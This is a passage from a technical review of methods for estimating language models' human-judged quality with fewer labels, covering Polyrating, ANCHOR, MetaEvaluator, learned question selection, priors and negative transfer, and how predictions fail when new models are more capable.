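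Suppose a model's base rating is 1200 and the prior's standard deviation, σ, is 30. A fit to its votes on Chinese questions alone gives a rating of 1280, with a standard error of 60. Because σ is half the standard error, the prior counts four times as much as the votes, and the combined rating is about 1216. With 16 times as many votes, the standard error would be 15, and the same estimate of 1280 would give a combined rating of 1264. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that with unlimited votes the ratings become the same as those from separate fits. The percentage of votes saved therefore depends on how many votes people have already cast.

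Dekoninck and colleagues use other evidence in a similar way. A language model judge's preferences count as another task. A benchmark question counts as a vote for the model that got it right, or as a tie if both models or neither did. The researchers rescale a benchmark's win rates to fit the human votes, because most models do well on an easy benchmark and would otherwise look too similar.

The method also estimates biases that affect all models. Being in the favoured position added about 38 rating points with the language model judge but only about 3 with human judges. For comparison, the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena were 50 points apart.

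### Which savings come from human votes

Dekoninck and colleagues measured how well the ratings predicted votes in a hidden test set. They compared Polyrating with separately fitted ratings after people had cast 10,000 votes of the relevant kind. All the savings in the table are in human votes.

| Extra information | What people vote on | Reported saving | What was held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Chatbot Arena questions | 59% | Test votes |
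| Language model judge | Chatbot Arena questions | 41% | Test votes |
| Votes on other tasks | Hard questions | 77% | Test votes on that task |
| Votes on other tasks | Chinese questions | 60% | Test votes on that task |
| Votes on other tasks | Coding questions | 40% | Test votes on that task |
| Votes on other models, including first versions | Later versions | 39% | Test votes on 43 later versions |

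The benchmark and the judge also require computation, since every model has to answer their questions. The benchmark, MixEval-Hard, uses these model runs instead of new human votes. Running the language model judge takes additional computation.

The paper's abstract gives the 59% as a saving for "new models", but the paper does not describe setting any new models aside in the experiment. The experiment increases the number of human votes while using benchmark results as extra evidence. This is closer to building a leaderboard from few votes than to adding one new model to an established leaderboard. Likewise, the 77% figure applies to a new task for models that people have already judged on other tasks.

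The definition of the saving is also unclear. Dekoninck and colleagues describe it as the fraction of extra votes that separate ratings need for equally good predictions. If this means extra votes relative to Polyrating's 10,000, the 77% is a saving of only about 44%, and the 59% and 41% become 37% and 29%. But they say the cost for new tasks can fall "up to fourfold", which fits 77% fewer votes.

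### Rating a new model without human votes

*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a new model's human rating before people have voted on it. Its method, ANCHOR, compares past human votes on the source models with language model judges' verdicts on them to learn how strongly each judge responds to a difference in human ratings, and how features such as length and formatting skew its verdicts. The judges then compare the new model with the source models, and ANCHOR converts their verdicts into a human rating.

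On Chatbot Arena, ANCHOR placed models more accurately than the methods it was compared with. Its formula allows the new model's responses to differ in typical length or format, provided that the old responses cover the same range. But it assumes that each judge's sensitivity and biases stay the same, and that the measured features account for all of the judge's bias. If the new model's mistakes cause judge errors that violate these assumptions, the rating can be wrong without anyone noticing, as with error rates taken from source models. Collecting more judge verdicts also cannot remove the uncertainty in the old human ratings.

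### Linking one version to the next

When a developer updates a model, the previous version's rating is an obvious starting point for estimating the new version's rating. Dekoninck and colleagues add a normal prior with mean zero to the difference between the base ratings of consecutive versions. They adapted the idea from a rating system for players whose skill changes over time, but they apply the prior at each release instead of at regular intervals.

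To test it, they set aside the votes on 43 of the 129 Chatbot Arena models that were later versions of others. Both rating methods could use all the remaining votes. The 39% saving came after 10,000 votes on the later versions, or roughly 230 for each. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to evaluating new models, although the remaining votes could include votes on models released after some of those versions.

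They apply the prior only to minor updates. Its mean of zero makes an improvement and a decline equally likely, which is reasonable when changes are small. On their leaderboard, for instance, the June version of GPT-4 is rated 22 points below the March version. A major update, such as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, usually brings a large improvement, which the prior would cause them to underestimate. Suppose the old rating is well established, σ is 20, and the estimate from the new model's votes alone is a gain of 100 points, which is correct, with a standard error of 30. The combined estimate would be a gain of only 31 points.

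Even without this prior, ordinary ratings can understate the difference between versions. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that when two versions of one model competed, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry ratings imply. A predicted win rate of 55% therefore becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. They attribute this to versions sharing most of their strengths and weaknesses, so that people decide on the few details that differ.

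The size of the effect is uncertain. It falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties, which are more common between versions than between unrelated models. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gives a similar figure, but its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. In one clear case, yi-large-preview won 65% of its 229 untied direct comparisons with yi-large, compared with the 55% chance of winning implied by the ratings. A developer deciding whether to replace an old version would therefore do better to collect votes between the two versions than to infer the result from their ratings against other models.

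## Learning an evaluation method from many earlier evaluations

An evaluator who reuses a judge or a score table still has to decide how to apply it to the new model. In meta-learning, a program learns how to do this from many past evaluations. Each evaluation is a training example that pairs what an evaluator could observe before scoring a model, such as its outputs on a dataset, with the model's actual score. The program may learn a starting point for estimating new models' scores, a rule for choosing items, or a predictor of where a model will fail.

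### Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data

*Cost-Effective Model Evaluation with Meta-Learning* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaEvaluator, a small neural network that estimates an unfamiliar model's accuracy on an unlabeled dataset. The paper applies it to image classification and to text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. A company could use MetaEvaluator to choose a model for its database before its experts have written any correct queries to compare against.

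The method begins by measuring how much the new data differ from the data the model was trained on. It compares the two sets' embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses internally to represent its inputs, in three ways. A Fréchet term compares their means and variances. A Mahalanobis term measures how far each new embedding is from the training mean, in units of the training standard deviation. For example, if the training embeddings have a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 1 and 2, a new embedding at (2, 2) has a distance of √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. A sliced Wasserstein term projects both sets onto several lines and compares their sorted positions on each.

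*An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models on Unseen and Unlabeled Data* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the method, explains why it uses all three terms. The Fréchet term rises when questions shift from needing one table to needing several. The Mahalanobis term responds to rare queries, and the Wasserstein term responds to changes in how a database is organised.

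To learn how these differences affect accuracy, MetaEvaluator needs examples with known answers. Pham and colleagues generated about 3.4 million text-to-SQL examples and 2.5 million images, at an estimated cost of $946. Programs wrote questions to fit existing queries and altered images without changing the object shown, so the answers were already known. The researchers then drew 30,000 subsets of 10,000 examples each. Each subset gives one training pair for each reference model, made up of the three measurements and the model's true accuracy.

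The estimate has the form

estimated accuracy = g(measurements, c),

where g is a network shared by all models and c is a list of 512 numbers specific to one model. Training alternates between the two. It adjusts each reference model's c to reduce the error on some subsets while g stays fixed, then adjusts g to reduce the error on other subsets while every c stays fixed. As a result, changing c alone should be enough to adapt the method to a new model.

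When a new model arrives, the evaluator runs it on some of the synthetic subsets, calculates its true accuracy on them, and adjusts a new c in about three steps. The network can then estimate the model's accuracy on the real, unlabelled dataset. Pham and colleagues report that this takes one to two minutes per model, after about three hours of one-time preparation.

The adaptation step works without people only because the synthetic data has an answer key that can be used to score any model. If the task were to write essays or give advice, people would have to judge the new model's outputs on the synthetic data before c could be adjusted. MetaEvaluator therefore saves people from labeling the inputs of a new dataset, but not from judging a new model's outputs on such tasks.

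### How accurate the estimates are

Pham and colleagues tested MetaEvaluator on five language models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3 70B, and five image classifiers, a mix of convolutional networks and vision transformers. None of these ten models was in the reference pool. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Text-to-SQL | Images |
|---|---|---|
| MetaEvaluator | 3.7 | 3.8 |
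| Accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| AutoEval (distance between datasets) | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| DoC (change in the model's confidence) | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| ATC (threshold on the model's confidence) | 17.7 | 17.5 |

No other method had an average error below 9.6 points. Labelling a random sample gives an average error of about 0.8 standard errors, so if the true accuracy is near one half, a random sample of about 120 labels would give an average error of 3.7 points.

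MetaEvaluator's advantage depends on how it learns from past evaluations. Pham and colleagues also tried MAML, a standard meta-learning algorithm that adjusts all the network's weights for each model. MAML's average error was 11.6 points, compared with 3.3 for MetaEvaluator in the same test. MAML seems to have done no better than averaging a model's accuracy on similar datasets.

For models available only through an online service, the method uses a separate language model to compute embeddings of their text outputs. Its average error on five such models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, was 4.7 points. This result is hard to interpret because the method compares a model's outputs on the new data with its outputs on its own training data, and outside evaluators do not have the training data for these three models.

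### What an estimate without labels cannot guarantee

Suppose two companies have identical databases and ask identical questions about "active customers". One company means customers who bought something in the last 30 days, and the other means the last 90 days. A model that knows neither definition writes the same queries for both, so the embeddings are the same and MetaEvaluator gives the same estimate. But the true accuracy could be high at one company and low at the other. No method that uses only unlabelled data can distinguish these cases.

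Pham and colleagues list prediction intervals among their aims, but the errors they report are averages over many datasets. An average error of 3.7 points does not show how far off a single estimate might be.

PPI++ cannot correct MetaEvaluator's estimate either, because PPI++ needs a score for every output and MetaEvaluator gives one number for the whole dataset. An evaluator can check that number against a random sample of labeled outputs. With 100 new labels and a true accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the check would reveal only large mistakes.

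### Learning which questions to ask

In *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) use past evaluations to learn which questions to give a new model. Their method has two parts, a predictor and a policy. The predictor, a type of network called a neural process, learns from source models' score records by predicting some of each model's scores from others. It can then fill in a new model's missing scores from the few that the evaluator has collected.

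Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the policy that chooses the questions, using source models for which they have every score. At each step, the policy receives the scores collected so far and the predictor's estimates of the rest, then picks the next question. The reward is the amount by which the new score reduces the predictor's average squared error on the remaining questions. If the error falls from 0.20 to 0.17, for example, the reward is 0.03.

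The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on models left out of training. "Plain average" is the average of the collected scores, without the predictor.

| Benchmark | Questions used | Random questions, plain average | Random questions, predictor | Policy and predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| HELM-Lite | 200 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
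| MMLU | 100 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 40 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

On the first four benchmarks, which don't need people to judge a new model's outputs, most of the improvement came from the predictor rather than the learned choice of questions. The policy that chooses the questions also works best with its own predictor. When Li and colleagues estimated MMLU scores with item response theory instead, the policy's questions gave an error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the anchors from tinyBenchmarks.

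Only the Chatbot Arena data consist of human verdicts, and the method hardly helped on them. Li and colleagues used people's votes on six models' answers to 80 questions, and held out all comparisons involving one of the models. When the questions were chosen at random, using the predictor made the estimate worse. The full method's error of 3.4 points was about the same as the plain average's, given the variation between runs. Choosing 40 questions with dissimilar text and averaging the votes gave an error of 3.2 points. There may have been too few votes on the other five models to learn from. Some votes were also missing, and when the policy selected one of these, the researchers used the predictor's own guess instead.

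The final estimate relies on the predictor without correction. The policy gives each question a probability and always picks the most probable one. If the evaluator instead drew questions at random with those probabilities, subject to a minimum for each question, they could apply LURE weights and get an unbiased estimate, though probably a noisier one.

### Predicting where an image model fails

*MetaAT* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines a learned predictor with such weights to estimate the loss of models that identify the kind of object each pixel in a photograph belongs to. Labels for this task are expensive because people have to trace the outlines of everything in the picture.

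A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, divides each photograph into 225 or 900 regions. It predicts the target model's loss in each region from the image, the target model's output and how uncertain that output is. People then label only a sample of the regions, which is drawn and weighted as in other active testing methods.

Su and colleagues tested the method on four target models and four datasets. With up to about 5% of the images labelled, its estimates were off by an average of 8.2% of the true loss, compared with 13.5% for random sampling. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, the method needs about 63% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Two earlier active testing methods did no better than random sampling, with average errors of 14.2% and 16.0%.

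Labelling regions instead of whole images saved far more. On one dataset, getting the error below 10% took at least 2.5% of the labels with whole images but less than 0.05% with regions. Random sampling also benefited, with an average error of 9.7% for the smallest regions, although people labelled at most about 0.08% of the area. These figures measure labelled area, not working time, and an annotator may have to study the whole photograph to label a small part of it.

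Su and colleagues train MetaAT's predictor on labelled images for which they can calculate the target model's own losses, so each new target requires retraining. Despite its name, MetaAT does not learn from evaluations of many models. Later work on language models, such as that of Berrada and colleagues, mostly avoids training a special predictor.

### How many independent examples there are

A method that learns from past evaluations needs examples that differ from one another. MetaEvaluator's 30,000 subsets contain 300 million entries drawn from fewer than 6 million examples, so each example appears in about 50 or more subsets on average. The reference models may also overlap. In their earlier text-to-SQL paper, Pham and colleagues describe a training pool with "shared backbone families", meaning many of the systems build on the same underlying models. They consider this an advantage because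 it makes the systems' internal representations more alike, but it also means each additional system adds less new information.

The correction for grouped labels gives an idea of the loss. If G families each contain B models, and ρ measures the resemblance within families, the evaluations carry as much information as

G × B / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

independent ones. With 10 families of 100 models and ρ at 0.5, 1,000 evaluations are worth about 20. Adding more models from the same families cannot raise the number above G/ρ, which is also 20.

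MetaEvaluator's average error was 3.1 points when the reference pool covered at least three quarters of the test models' architectures, and 7.5 points when it covered less than a quarter. About 30 random labels would also give an error of 7.5 points. Pham and colleagues call this graceful degradation and point out that the error is still lower than the other methods' errors. But an evaluator with a new architecture cannot tell from unlabelled data which of these errors to expect.

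There are even fewer changes between generations. Each earlier change gives an evaluator only one example of whether a method still works on the next generation, however many models each generation contains. If a method has worked through four independent changes without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 successes in a row. The 17 successive leaders on Epoch AI's index provide only 16 changes, and some of those were probably minor updates from the same company.

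### Tests on later models

Li and colleagues' experiment on the Open LLM Leaderboard comes close to the situation an evaluator faces. They collected scores for 2,084 models, trained on 1,000 chosen by evaluation date, and tested on the most recently evaluated ones. This split produced the errors of 1.8 points on the leaderboard and 1.3 on MMLU. However, an old model submitted late counts as new, and the averages do not show whether the error was larger for the most capable models. The experiment also used only one cutoff date, so it is a single example of moving from older to newer models.

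Li and colleagues also trained the method on openly available models and tested it on proprietary ones using AlpacaEval, then did the reverse using HELM-Lite. In both cases, the method needed more questions than before to reach the same error. Fixed sets of questions chosen using the source models' scores did badly. They suggest that evaluators may have to keep retraining the predictor and the policy as new models appear, but they did not test this.

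None of these research groups trained a method on past changes in model generation and tested it on a later one. To do so, researchers would need to go back to each major release, apply the method using only what was available at the time, and record its error. They could then train on the earlier records and check whether the result predicts the error at the next release. Chatbot Arena's votes cover several years and might be enough for a first attempt, but each release would add only one example.

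## Judging whether the earlier task is close enough

Old evaluations help with a new one only if they predict how people will judge the new outputs. Task relatedness is how well lessons from one task or set of models predict human labels on another. It depends partly on whether the model, the task, or both are new. For example, only the task was new when Dekoninck and colleagues used votes on other tasks to rate known models on coding or Chinese questions.

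### A new model, a new task, or both

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested all three cases in *ProEval*. Their method predicts a model's chance of failing each item in a benchmark and updates these predictions as the evaluator labels a few items. If earlier models have answered the same items, the method learns from their scores which items models tend to fail together. If the benchmark is new, the method assumes that items with similar wording have similar results.

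The researchers estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on nine benchmarks, using labels on 1% of the items in each. The table summarises the errors in these estimates, in percentage points.

| What is new | Average error | Median error | Better than random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 1.9 | 1.6 | 9 of 9 benchmarks |
| Only the task | 7.3 | 4.5 | 4 of 9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6 of 9 |
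| Random sampling, no old scores | 6.7 | 6.3 | – |

Old scores on the same items cut the average error by more than two thirds. On a new task, the method's average error was slightly higher than random sampling's. When both the model and the task were new, the method started every item at a 50% chance of failure and relied only on the item's wording, so it carried over almost nothing from earlier evaluations. It still did about as well as the version trained on other benchmarks' scores.

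These averages depend heavily on DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations, where the errors on a new task were about 25 points. One percent of DICES is only three or four conversations. Without DICES, the average errors are 5.0 points for a new task, 4.7 when both are new, and 6.3 for random sampling. The figures also come from a single target model.

Four of the nine benchmarks, including DICES, use human safety labels. A model passes an item if its safety verdict matches the human label, so these are labels on inputs. When only the model was new, the average error was 2.9 points on these four benchmarks and 1.1 on the other five.

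### Why surface similarity is only a clue

Two tasks can look the same and still have different human labels. Suppose people once judged a chatbot's answers for safety and now judge the same answers for helpfulness. A refusal to discuss medicine doses might be labeled safe but unhelpful. A judge model trained on the safety labels would often be wrong on the new task, even though it was trained on the same answers.

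Tasks that look different can also be related. Huang and colleagues used safety labels on text conversations from DICES to help estimate results on DIVE, a set of images with human safety labels. With 15 labelled images, adding the text data reduced the error from 11.1 points to 5.5. They describe this experiment as preliminary.

The error also depended on which earlier model supplied the old scores. Gemma 3 27B was a good source for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an error below 1 point, but Gemma 3 12B, a smaller version of the same model, led to errors above 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro, which comes from the same company, led to errors above 7 points.

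In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) studied this question using published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered about 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method predicts missing scores from patterns in the available ones. They hid half of each model's scores, predicted them, and repeated the test after removing some of the remaining data. The table gives p-values, which are the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the removed data made no difference.

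| Data removed | Percentage error | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a correlation of 0.95 or more with the target model | below 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Models from the same company | 0.011 | 0.094 |
| Benchmarks with a correlation of 0.85 or more with the target benchmark | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Benchmarks on the same topic | 0.832 | 0.725 |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos required a p-value below 0.01. By that standard, removing the correlated models or benchmarks made predictions worse, while removing models from the same company or benchmarks on the same topic had no clear effect. The result for companies is close to the threshold, so a weak effect is possible. The study used published benchmark scores and collected no new human labels.

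A high correlation can also mislead if it comes from only a few models. GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search, had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both. All five were leading models, and the strongest overall tended to do best on each benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the correlation does not show that one skill predicts the other.

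### How many labels a prior is worth

An evaluator can express relatedness as a number of labels. Suppose earlier evaluations supply a prior for the target model's score. Let t be the standard deviation of true scores around the prior's predictions, and s² the variance of a single human label. The average of n labels has a variance of s²/n, and the prior has a variance of t². The two are equally precise when

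n = s² / t².

The prior is therefore worth s²/t² labels. For pass-or-fail labels with half the outputs good, s² is 0.25:

| Scatter t | Value of the prior |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 labels |
| 5 points | 100 labels |
| 10 points | 25 labels |
| 15 points | 11 labels |

The final estimate weights the prior and the fresh labels in proportion to these numbers. With 100 fresh labels and a scatter of 5 points, the prior and the fresh labels each get half the weight.

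To estimate t, the evaluator can predict each old score from the other evaluations and measure the gaps. These gaps should come from the same kind of change the evaluator now faces. Leaving out one model at a time estimates t for a new model on an old task, but t may be much larger for a new task. In Huang and colleagues' results, the average error was almost four times as large when the task was new. If t grew in the same proportion, the prior would be worth about a fifteenth as many labels.

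A few old evaluations give only a rough estimate of t. Suppose an evaluator has five earlier gaps with a typical size of 5 points. If such gaps follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for t runs from 3.1 to 12.3 points, so the prior could be worth from 17 to 257 labels. With 27 gaps of the same typical size, the range narrows to 54 to 160 labels.

### When a prior makes the estimate worse

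Negative transfer occurs when adding old data makes an estimate worse than it would be with the target data alone. *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) lists it among the major open problems in transfer learning, the statistical study of reusing data from related tasks.

Let d be the real gap between the prior's prediction and the target model's true score, and w the weight on the prior. The mean squared error of the combined estimate is

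(1 − w)² × s²/n + w² × d².

With 100 fresh labels and s² = 0.25, an estimate from the labels alone has a mean squared error of 0.0025, which corresponds to a standard error of 5 points. The table shows the combined estimate's mean squared error as a multiple of 0.0025.

| Real gap | Half the weight on the prior | One fifth of the weight on the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 0.68 |
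| 10 points | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 15 points | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 points | 4.25 | 1.28 |

When the prior gets half the weight, a gap of 15 points makes the mean squared error 2.5 times that of the labels alone, the same error as 40 labels with no prior. The prior stops helping when the gap exceeds about 9 points. Giving the prior a fifth of the weight, as if it were worth 25 labels, raises that limit to 15 points, but the prior then helps less when its prediction is accurate.

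The reported interval is also too narrow. An evaluator who believes t is 5 points would report a margin of 6.9 points. If the real gap is 15 points, such intervals contain the true score only about 41% of the time.

Fresh labels can reveal the conflict, though not reliably in a small sample. If t really is 5 points, the prior's prediction and the average of 100 labels should typically differ by √(t² + s²/n), or 7.1 points. A test at the 5% level would flag differences above 13.9 points and would detect a real gap of 15 points about 59% of the time. With 1,000 labels, the test would almost always detect that gap. Using the prior despite a 15-point gap would then give a mean squared error 1.6 times that of the 1,000 labels alone, even though the prior's weight would be only 9%.

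Unlike λ in PPI++, the prior's weight does not shrink automatically when the new labels contradict the prediction, so a poor prior biases the estimate unless the evaluator reduces the weight.

To prevent negative transfer, Huang and colleagues group models by their scores on other benchmarks and use only source models from the target model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, the method gives no estimate. They report that unsuitable source models can raise the error up to 100-fold, though the ratio is this large partly because the best errors were well below 1 point. Grouping requires the target model's scores on other benchmarks, so in their tests with a completely new model, they had to use all the source models.

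The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the new model's scores follow the same distribution as the source models' scores. An unusual new model would violate that assumption, and the estimate could then be biased.

### Predicting results on other tasks

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) examines how well a model's answers on some tasks predict its accuracy on others. The researchers collected right-or-wrong results from 65 language models on 109,564 items in 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they treated 55 models as source models and 10 as new. They fitted an item response model with several kinds of ability to the source models' results and chose items adaptively for each new model.

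| Items the new model answered | Error on the same task | Error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.5 points | just under 7 points |
| 128 | 3.4 points | just under 6 points |

For the same-task errors, the new model answered items from one task, and the researchers predicted its accuracy on further items from that task. For the other errors, it answered items from 16 tasks, and the researchers predicted its accuracy on 112 other tasks. Because the setups differ, the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more answers help much less when they come from other tasks. Using eight times as many items reduced the error by 38% on the same task and by only about 14% on other tasks.

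The researchers measured each model's accuracy on 128 held-out items per task, so chance could account for up to about 3.5 points of the prediction error. With an average error of 6 points, the prediction is about as accurate as an estimate from 45 labels on the new task, or nearly 70 after allowing for the largest plausible effect of chance. The errors varied between tasks, and SQuAD, a reading test, remained hard to predict even after 128 items.

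The other tasks were new only to the 10 test models. The 55 source models had already answered all the items, so the method had data on how hard each one was. The experiment therefore tested new models on known tasks. Predictions would probably be worse for a task that no model has tried. The experiment also scored answers as right or wrong and used no human verdicts on outputs.

For a fixed number of items, predictions for other tasks improved when the items came from more tasks. An evaluator who wants to know about a model's general abilities could therefore spread the human labels across many tasks.

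### Using older models as sources

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested whether the age of the source models matters. They sorted their 84 models by release date and divided them into thirds. They trained the method on either the oldest or the middle third, gave it three scores for each model in the newest third, and had it predict the remaining scores. Predictions were better with the middle third, with a p-value of 0.002 for both measures of error. The p-value indicates a consistent improvement but does not measure its size. The middle third may also have been closer to the newest models in ability, so the test does not separate the effect of age from the difficulty of predicting stronger models.

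In a second experiment, the researchers tested the method on 27 models. For each one, they trained the method only on models released earlier, then revealed some of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures exaggerate the improvement because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error, and for a model with only 21 scores, ten is almost half. For the three models with more than 60 scores each, the error with ten known scores was 4.2 to 5.7 points.

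If the errors follow a normal distribution, a median error of 9.2 points corresponds to a t of 13.6 points. The prediction would then be only as informative as about 13 pass-or-fail labels when half the outputs are good. It would be as informative as about 35 labels if the median error were 5.7 points, and about 65 if it were 4.2 points.

The researchers also trained a program to estimate each prediction's error from how much different prediction methods disagreed and how much related data was available. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of the predictions that the program rated most reliable, compared with 4.6 for all of them. To build such a program for human evaluations, an evaluator would need many old predictions that had later been checked against people's labels.

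### Using English labels for other languages

In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) tested a judge trained on human labels for English texts in other languages, without using any labels in those languages for training. The judge decides whether a text is faithful to its sources. A language model first writes a list of questions, such as whether a summary presents speculation as fact, then answers each question about a text with a score from 1 to 10. A small neural network, trained on the English labels, turns the scores into a verdict.

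The two datasets are MEMERAG, which contains answers to questions, and mFACE, which contains news summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy for the non-English languages, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts. All the judges used the language model Qwen3-235B.

| Judge | MEMERAG | mFACE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 76.7% | 70.1% |
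| RocketEval, the best earlier method | 78.1% | 72.0% |
| Questions, with the language model giving the verdict | 77.2% | 74.3% |
| Questions, with a network trained on English labels | 81.6% | 74.9% |

The last two judges use the same questions and scores, so the difference between them shows what the English labels added. That difference was about 4 points on MEMERAG but only 0.6 points on mFACE. If half the texts are faithful and the judge is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful ones, the English labels raise the share of human labels saved from about 30% to 40% on MEMERAG, and from about 24% to 25% on mFACE.

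Similarity to English did not predict which languages would benefit. On MEMERAG, the English labels added 6.3 points for Hindi and 2.8 for German, which is much closer to English. On mFACE, they added 2.2 points for Amharic and 0.1 for French.

For Burmese, they reduced accuracy by 1.9 points. The trained judge reached 67.7%, compared with 70.2% for a plain instruction. Some of this difference could be chance, because there were only three runs. But the trained judge also did worse than a plain instruction in Burmese with two of the four other language models Sheth and colleagues tried.

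The benefit also depended on the language model. With OSS-120B, a plain instruction already gave a balanced accuracy of about 81% on MEMERAG, and the trained judge was only 0.3 points better on either dataset. An evaluator whose judge already performs well with a plain instruction may therefore gain little from old labels in another language.

To see why transfer worked better for some languages, Sheth and colleagues measured which questions best predicted human verdicts in each one. On mFACE, limiting the judge to the ten most important English questions generally reduced accuracy more in languages whose most important questions differed from those in English. Burmese was among the least similar to English in this respect. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and they found no clear pattern on MEMERAG. Measuring the questions' importance also required human labels in every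 language, so an evaluator with only English labels could not have used this method to predict the poor result in Burmese.

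## What goes wrong when the new model is more capable

Developers usually release a new model because it is better than the last one, so the target model may be more capable than any source model. Capability shift is a change between generations in what models can do or how they fail. It can make old evaluations misleading for several reasons:

- A judge may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones on harder work.
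- The target may pass almost every item that used to separate models.
- Items that were hard for all the source models may be easy for the target, while some easier ones remain difficult.
- Human reference answers may be worse than the target's outputs.
- If the developer trained the target to score well with a judge, its scores may have risen faster than its quality.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

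Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from 50 of its items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. When they chose the source models at random, most methods had average errors more than 20% below that of a plain average over 50 random items. One of the best and simplest methods draws the items at random and uses a regression, fitted to the source models, to predict the full score from the results on those items. Its error was 37% lower than the plain average's. A plain average would need about two and a half times as many items to match it.

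They then used the weaker models as source models and the strongest as targets. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the regression more than halved the error when the source models covered the full range of accuracy. When all the source models were below 80% accuracy, the regression still helped with targets of similar accuracy, but its predictions became much worse for more accurate targets.

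In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) repeated this test with a stronger method of their own. The method, mRMR, selects items whose results are informative about the full score and overlap little with one another. A regression then predicts the full score from the results on single items and pairs of items.

The three tests used seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 30 source models and a tenth of the items. In the first test, both source and target models came from the whole range of ability. In the other two, the targets were the strongest 30% of models, and the source models came from the weakest 70% in one test and the weakest 50% in the other. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

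| Method | Whole range | Weakest 70% as sources | Weakest 50% as sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with regression | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with regression | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Random items, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The plain average's error hardly changed, so the strong models were not inherently much harder to measure. mRMR went from the best method to one of the worst. It was as accurate as a random sample about three times as large when the source models came from the whole range, but only as accurate as one about a ninth as large when they came from the weakest half. It also put 24% of the pairs of target models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the plain average.

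Zhang and colleagues introduced augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) for this situation. It fits a separate regression for each target, using the random items that the target has answered, to predict the target's result on an item from the source models' results on that item. It then corrects the average prediction as prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average score, with λ = 1. AIPW is not exactly unbiased, because it uses the same items to fit the regression and to correct it, but the bias disappears as the target answers more items.

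AIPW had the lowest error in both tests on stronger models, although its 95% intervals overlapped those of the plain average. Its advantage over the plain average was equivalent to about 27% of the items when the source models covered the whole range, but only about 12% when they came from the weakest half. AIPW therefore lost much of this advantage but remained accurate, while mRMR, which lacks AIPW's correction, was typically off by about 10 points.

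An evaluator who used human pass-or-fail verdicts instead of benchmark results would face the same problem, probably with far fewer source models to learn from.

### Why old items mislead

Bowyer and colleagues noticed that their method tends to predict scores that are too low for the best models and too high for the worst. They advise against using its item sets for models much better or worse than the source models.

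For example, suppose the source models scored between 25% and 55%, and a simple regression fitted to them predicts a score of 25% plus 3 percentage points for each right answer on ten chosen items. It predicts 55% for a target model that gets all ten right, whether the model's true score is 60% or 90%, because the items that separated the source models well cannot separate models that pass all of them.

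Item response theory describes the same loss in terms of information. An item with a discrimination of 2 gives 1 unit of information about a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, but only 0.07 units about a model 2 units more able. It would take about 14 such items to get as much information about the more able model as one item gives about the first.

The tinyBenchmarks method, which uses item response theory, did better than the regressions, though its error rose from 2.4 to 4.3 points. This may be because its ability scale has no upper limit, so it can place a target above every source model. It still assumes that the items keep their relative difficulty, which can change with a new generation of models.

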